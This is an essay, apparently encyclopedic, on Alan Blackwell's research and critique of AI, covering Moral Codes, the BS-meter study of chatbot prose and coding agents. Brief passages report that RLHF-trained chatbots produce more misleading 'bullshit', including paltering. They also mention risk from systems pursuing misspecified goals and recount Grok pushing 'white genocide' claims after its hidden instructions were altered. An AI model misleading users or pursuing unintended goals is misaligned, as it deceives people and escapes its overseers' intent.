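Blackwell was interested in technology for poorer countries well before he researched AI there. He directed Bridging the Global Digital Divides, a programme that divided more than £1.5 million between four projects on computing in rural and developing economies. Later he, Good and Lara Allen founded what became Cambridge Global Challenges, which supports research on the United Nations' development goals and concentrates on the poorest half of the world's population. This interest also led to Coda, a tool that researchers and translators at the charity Africa's Voices Foundation use to sort Somali text messages by theme. A person labels some messages, and machine learning helps label the rest.

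He then planned a year of fieldwork, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa, to ask what AI would look like if people had invented it there, but the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted the fieldwork. In 2021 he published *Inventing artificial intelligence in Ethiopia* with Addisu Damena and Tesfa Tegegne of Bahir Dar University. Blackwell describes the paper as a survey of the cultural, commercial and policy conditions in which Ethiopian AI researchers work.

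In Namibia, Blackwell worked in the Kalahari town of Tsumkwe with the HCI researcher Nicola Bidwell and local colleagues. One of their subjects was Bayesian probability, the mathematics of changing a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, and that a path is wet on 90% of rainy days but only 10% of dry ones. For someone who finds the path wet, the chance that it has rained is

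(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

In a probabilistic programming language, the programmer might describe only how rain makes paths wet, and the computer works backwards from a wet path to infer whether it rained. Each run of the program produces one possible course of events.

"Computing a Pluriversal Future" (2025), which Blackwell wrote with Bidwell and Charlie Nqeisji, compares Western approaches to designing machine learning and probabilistic languages with the storytelling traditions of the Ju/'hoansi people of the Nyae Nyae conservancy. "Pluriversal" means having room for many worldviews, and the paper treats these traditions as an alternative way of thinking about the principles of machine learning. The fieldwork is at an early stage, and Blackwell describes the findings in a 2022 chapter about it as preliminary.

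In "Making relations", also from 2025, he, Billie Lythberg, Rachel Maunganui Wolfgramm and Albert Refiti develop Māori and Pacific perspectives on AI. Their research methods, wānanga and talanoa, are traditional Māori and Pacific forms of learning and discussion, and so come from the knowledge traditions they were writing about. They propose re-imagining AI from the knowledge people hold in crafts and in the body, most of which is missing from the text that large language models (LLMs) learn from.

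Blackwell's PhD student Joycelyn Longdon studies similar questions in Ghana, where she works with people who live beside the Bosomtwe Range Forest Reserve on monitoring wildlife through sound recordings. Her research with Blackwell and others, including colleagues at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, covers how to listen to what the community wants from the technology and how to build trust through "dynamic consent", in which people can revise their permission during a project.

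Some of this work overlaps with that of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the ethics and social effects of AI. Blackwell developed a course on the social theory of design with Tomasz Hollanek of the centre, and taught it to students on the master's degree in the ethics of AI, among others. The course did not run in 2025/26. Blackwell has also written two papers with Abdullah Hasan Safir, who took a master's degree at the centre and is now his PhD student. Hollanek co-wrote one, on colonial perspectives in generative AI. Kerry McInerney, who had supervised Safir's master's research, co-wrote the other, on how AI ethics favours knowledge from the Global North. Blackwell's Cambridge homepage mentions the course but lists no appointment at the centre.

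## Moral Codes and the critique of AI

Blackwell's criticism of AI grew out of his work on notation. A spreadsheet user can read the formula behind a total, but someone whose spam filter hides a message has nothing comparable to read, because the filter works from statistics about millions of other messages. In "Interacting with an Inferred World" (2015), Blackwell argued that HCI had taken its theories from an age of explicit rules and plans, while people increasingly dealt with systems driven by statistical models. He also proposed ways to make such systems more humane.

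Four years later he addressed anthropologists in "Objective Functions: (In)humanity and Inequity in Artificial Intelligence" (2019). An objective function is the formula that scores a learning system during training, which adjusts the system to improve the score. People choose this formula, although its name sounds neutral. A video site that scores recommendations by viewing time will get a system that keeps people watching, whether or not they are glad afterwards.

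### Control systems and imitations of people

Blackwell separates automatic control from the imitation of people in "The Two Kinds of Artificial Intelligence, or How Not to Confuse Objects and Subjects" (2023) and again early in *Moral Codes*. A thermostat is a simple control system that compares the measured temperature with a setting and switches the boiler on or off. Anyone with a thermometer can check whether it works. A chatbot imitates a person. The classic standard for imitation is Alan Turing's test of 1950, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges written messages with it cannot tell it from a human. The result depends on the judge's impression, so it is subjective, unlike a temperature reading.

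Blackwell has built or proposed control systems himself. In 1990, at Cambridge Consultants, he designed a solar-powered robot lawnmower that he called an "electric sheep". The company dropped it because it feared someone would steal it.

In *Re:Generating the Tools of Knowledge*, Blackwell (2024) accepts that recent systems have largely met Turing's challenge of imitating humans, but he argues that passing the test proves little. McCarty, who announced the online manuscript of *Moral Codes* to a digital humanities mailing list in 2023, summarised the point by saying that the easiest way to pass is to make humans more stupid.

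The distinction is useful, but some current systems fall on both sides of it. A coding agent, an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps, learned to write by imitating human text, but whether its program sorts a list correctly can be measured, just as the temperature of a room can.

### The case for better programming languages

*Moral Codes* (Blackwell, 2024), published that August, starts its argument from attention, which is limited by a person's waking hours. The opening chapter is called "Are You Paying Attention?" and the next is "Would You Like Me to Do the Rest?", an offer that software could make when someone repeats a task. Excel's Flash Fill works this way. When a user with a column of full names types the first surname or two in the next column, Excel offers to fill in the rest. Deciding whether to accept is a small case of attention investment, Blackwell's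 model of when programming is worth the effort.

The next part of the argument concerns control. If Flash Fill guesses wrongly about a double-barrelled surname, the user needs a way to find out what rule it followed and correct it. According to McCarty's summary, people must be able to give a computer instructions, understand what it is doing and change it on their own terms. A programming language meets all three conditions for those who can read it, because they can inspect a program before running it and alter one line while leaving the rest alone. An instruction to an LLM is easier to write, but the same words may produce different results on different days, and the user cannot open the model to find the rule behind an answer.

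Blackwell therefore wants programming languages that more people can use, and he sums up the requirements in the title:

- **M**ore **O**pen **R**epresentations: people can see and share how the software represents their information.
- **A**ccess to **L**earning: a beginner can find out how it works by using it.
- **C**ontrol **O**ver **D**igital **E**xpression**S**: people decide what they make with it, instead of choosing from what a company offers.

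"Code" here covers far more than the languages of professional programmers. A spreadsheet formula or a child's Sonic Pi tune also counts.

His main historical example is Smalltalk, which Alan Kay and his colleagues developed at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto in the 1970s. Smalltalk was a programming language and a complete graphical environment. Its windows and menus were Smalltalk programs, and a user could open one, change its code and see the result without restarting the machine. Children used it to build their own drawing tools. Apple and later Microsoft sold computer systems with windows and menus, but most of their customers got no comparable way to change them. Smalltalk is good evidence that an open system of this kind is technically possible, but weaker evidence that the public wants one, since most people accepted the closed version and few looked for an open one.

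### "Oops! We automated bullshit"

In November 2023, after the British government's summit on AI safety, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Elon Musk on stage. Musk told him that AI was a "magic genie" that would end the need for work. Blackwell replied on 9 November with a blog post, *Oops! We Automated Bullshit*, suggesting that Britain would gain more from regulating bullshit than from regulating AI.

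Blackwell used the word "bullshit" in two technical senses. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a bullshitter as someone who pays no attention to whether a statement is true, unlike a liar, who knows the truth and hides it. Blackwell argued that LLMs fit this description because they learn from facts and bullshit together, and "there is no algorithm in ChatGPT to check which parts are true". The anthropologist David Graeber used "bullshit jobs" for work that even the people who do it consider pointless. Blackwell expected chatbots to have their greatest economic effect in such jobs, by writing reports that nobody needs.

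When a policy newsletter asked Blackwell for a more scholarly version of the post, he had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite it and declared that he had used automated tools. A human copy editor then made more than 100 changes and, according to Blackwell, spent longer on the article than he did.

He also had a practical argument against regulating "AI" as such. He asked several academic publishers for a technical definition, and some referred him to official ones so broad that they would cover the thermostat on his boiler. This is a fair complaint about those definitions, but his alternative of regulating bullshit has the same problem, because bullshit would hardly be easier to define. A law could instead set rules for particular uses or for models above a certain capability.

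### A meter for bullshit

A year later, in *The BS-meter* (Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues, 2024), Blackwell and three Cambridge colleagues tried to measure the bullshit he had accused chatbots of producing. They used 1,000 articles from the journal *Nature* as examples of clear, factual writing. They then gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, the titles of real *Nature* articles and the journal's instructions to authors, and asked it to write the articles. ChatGPT did not have the findings, so it made them up, including tables of data.

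The team trained two classifiers to tell the real articles from the invented ones. One used the frequency of distinctive words and the other the contexts in which words appear. An early version recognised *Nature* articles by their references to figures, so the researchers removed words such as "fig". Both classifiers then separated the two sets perfectly. The researchers combined them into a scale from 0 (like *Nature*) to 100 (like ChatGPT), on which a text equally close to both scores 50.

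In the first experiment they scored 45 British party manifestos from 1945 to 2005 and 45 transcripts of everyday speech, such as school lessons and family conversations. The manifestos averaged 49.36 and the transcripts 9.40, a difference far too large to be chance. The team concluded that "Ordinary people speak like scientists, while politicians talk like ChatGPT." The second half of that sentence goes too far, because a score of 49.36 is almost exactly halfway between *Nature* and ChatGPT. The manifestos also differ from the transcripts in medium as well as politics, since they are edited prose rather than speech. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to score nonpolitical formal writing.

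For the second experiment they collected 50 texts associated with Graeber's bullshit jobs and 50 with other work, ten for each of his five categories on either side. Their average scores were:

| Category | Texts from "bullshit jobs" | Score | Contrast texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flunkies | Biographies of chief executives | 54.96 | Biographies of engineers | 13.28 |
| Goons | Corporate mission statements | 62.43 | Whistleblowing, public health and human rights information | 40.22 |
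| Duct tapers | Policies on complaints, delays and refunds | 42.50 | Instructions for repairs and building | 31.08 |
| Box tickers | Texts by or about compliance officers | 24.38 | Writing by farmers, nurses, builders and others | 20.71 |
| Taskmasters | Statements by leadership experts | 47.16 | Job descriptions for work such as laundry and road repair | 25.14 |

Trevisan and colleagues give the overall averages as 52.47 and 28.87. With ten texts in every group, however, the scores in the table average 46.3 and 26.1, so one set of figures must contain a mistake. The direction of the result is the same either way. A larger problem is that the researchers chose the texts themselves, and some of the contrasts are partly due to genre. Mission statements, for example, have to follow the conventions of their genre, whoever writes them.

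The meter measures style and doesn't check facts. The researchers did not test it on true statements written in ChatGPT's style or false ones written in the style of *Nature*. They acknowledge that they can only say it detects "some patterns of language use", though they also call the two experiments compelling evidence that they are measuring bullshit. A team of students later replicated the results with their own classifier, which makes it more likely that the pattern is real but doesn't establish what it means.

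The paper also refines Blackwell's earlier charge. Trevisan and colleagues distinguish the LLM, which has learned many uses of language, from the layer that turns it into a chatbot. This layer includes hidden instructions and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The researchers blame the chatbot layer and say that a different one could bring out other uses of language. Their experiments could not test this because they did not score an LLM without the layer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supplies some of the missing evidence, reporting that RLHF increased every kind of bullshit measured, including empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

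Some critics reject the word "bullshit" altogether. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that only something with beliefs and intentions can be indifferent to truth, so calling a language model indifferent is a category mistake. This is awkward for Trevisan and colleagues, who reject the term "hallucination" because an LLM has no mind. They have a reasonable answer, which is to apply "bullshit" to the whole arrangement of model, company and market, since the people who decided what the chatbot's training would reward can be indifferent to truth.

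### Superintelligence

In a passage of *Moral Codes* quoted by Axbom (2024), Blackwell discusses the belief that more powerful learning algorithms will come to think like humans, with emotions and consciousness. He calls this belief hard to justify on technical grounds and repeats a joke that compares it to expecting an aeroplane to lay an egg once it flies fast enough. In a later essay, he remarks that AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, appears in the middle of the word "magic" and might go well with "manipulative" or "charlatan".

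In the 2023 blog post, Blackwell cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for the view that the greatest risk from AI is "super-persuasive" text with no intelligence behind it. He compared such text to the rhetoric of Donald Trump and Boris Johnson. This was a selective use of Hinton, who six months earlier had signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

The joke about the egg works against the claim that AI will become conscious, but the argument for existential risk does not need that claim. It concerns systems that effectively pursue a goal that is not quite what people wanted. In Blackwell's terms, that is a failure of a control system. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave a warning of this kind in 1960, before computers could convincingly imitate people. Blackwell's distinction between control and imitation therefore leaves the risk in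 place, and it helps explain why a machine without feelings could still be dangerous.

### Maker and critic

In *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, Blackwell (2025) describes moving between building AI and criticising it. He borrows the "two cultures" from C. P. Snow, who complained in 1959 that educated people in Britain knew too little science. Blackwell thinks the deeper division in universities is between people who make things and people who criticise them. When he asks himself where he stands, he answers "Uncomfortably." He believes his emergency system for the London Underground is still in use.

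His model is Philip Agre, an AI researcher at MIT in the 1980s who turned to social science. Agre noticed that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names such as "thinking" or "reasoning" and then treated the names as findings, even though a computer runs a program the same way whatever its parts are called. He wanted AI builders to learn enough philosophy and social theory to notice such mistakes, but he also thought philosophers could contribute little unless they built something. He called this combination critical technical practice.

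In 2024 Blackwell, Michael Lee and Advait Sarkar published an experiment with Copilot, a tool that uses an LLM to suggest code. Blackwell says it examined how much information programmers add when the model has already suggested names for the parts of a program. In information theory, choosing a name to which the model gives probability *p* adds −log₂ *p* bits, so a name with a probability of one half adds one bit and a name with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten. The text-entry program Dasher uses the same mathematics. In ordinary programming, a name such as "unpaid_invoices" shows the next reader what the programmer had in mind, but if the programmer simply accepts whatever the model suggests, the name mostly shows what the model predicted.

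In the 2025 essay he also contrasts descriptive AI, in which people write down what the system should know, with reactive AI, which learns by observing and imitating. The expert systems of the 1980s were descriptive, while LLMs are reactive. He writes that LLMs are "purely imitative" at a technical level, but that their output looks like a description because it consists of words. He also sees a problem with descriptive AI, since a standard description can exclude the knowledge of people who had no part in writing it, a concern of his research in Africa and the Pacific. But he considers "agentic AI", which treats instructions to an LLM as if they were a program, one of the more dangerous trends, and warns that it could give more power to totalitarians behind "a façade of statistical consensus".

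### Coding agents and the argument for code

The most practical objection to *Moral Codes* is that most people will never learn to program. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, quotes a largely sympathetic review by Christopher Newfield, who finds it hard to imagine programming skills spreading in a country where fewer than half of adults read a book each year. Newfield concludes that society has to try anyway. Blackwell could add that millions of people already program when they use spreadsheets, though they would never call it programming.

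By 2026 there was another answer, less comfortable for Blackwell. McCormack and Krol write in *Does AI Herald the End of Creative Coding?* (2026) that anyone can now create custom software without knowing much about programming. Telos' *Learning to Code, Part 3* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that "99% of the time" programmers now direct agents instead of writing the code themselves. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) summarises an essay by Paul Taylor, a professor of health informatics, on how AI went from writing fragments of code to developing, testing and maintaining whole systems.

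This defeats the claim that people need to write code to get a computer to do what they want. Blackwell's own model of attention investment explains why. In the earlier example of renaming 200 files, writing a script had an expected cost of 1,200 seconds. Suppose that a request to an agent takes 30 seconds to type and fails one time in ten, leaving the worker to do the 2,000-second job by hand. The expected cost is then

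30 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 230 seconds.

The calculation holds only if the worker notices the failure. If the agent gives 20 files the wrong names without warning, the harm depends on who needs those files and when. Agents have made programs much easier to write, and a larger share of the remaining effort now goes into checking them.

The charge of bullshit is also much weaker now where something other than the model can check the answer. Agents run their programs, read the error messages and try again, and AI systems have produced new theorems with proofs that a computer has checked step by step. Blackwell's remark that ChatGPT had no algorithm for checking the truth was reasonable in 2023, but it does not describe these systems. It still applies to much of what people ask chatbots for, such as a reference for a colleague or advice about a quarrel, because no test can check those answers.

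Machine-checked proofs lend some support to his argument for notation. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to read the statement to judge whether it means what mathematicians had in mind. Someone also has to read software code, because it can pass all its tests if the tests left something out. An agent can explain the code in plain language, which helps people who can't read it, but they have to trust the explanation.

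Blackwell was still writing about notation in May 2026. *Conversations With, Among, and About Machines* (Blackwell, 2026) begins with the engineer Franz Reuleaux, who in 1875 proposed a notation for the movements of machinery that he thought much better than Charles Babbage's.

His argument about control has held up best, and agents could give users either more control or less. A user who asks an agent for a short script can keep, share and change it without the agent. This comes close to what Blackwell advocates in *Moral Codes*, provided that the user can learn to read the language. If the agent instead does the job directly each time, the user has nothing to keep and depends on a company that sets the price and can alter the system's behaviour at any time. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations,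 an episode that Blackwell cites in his 2025 essay. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's hidden instructions and then published the instructions, though only the company could change them.
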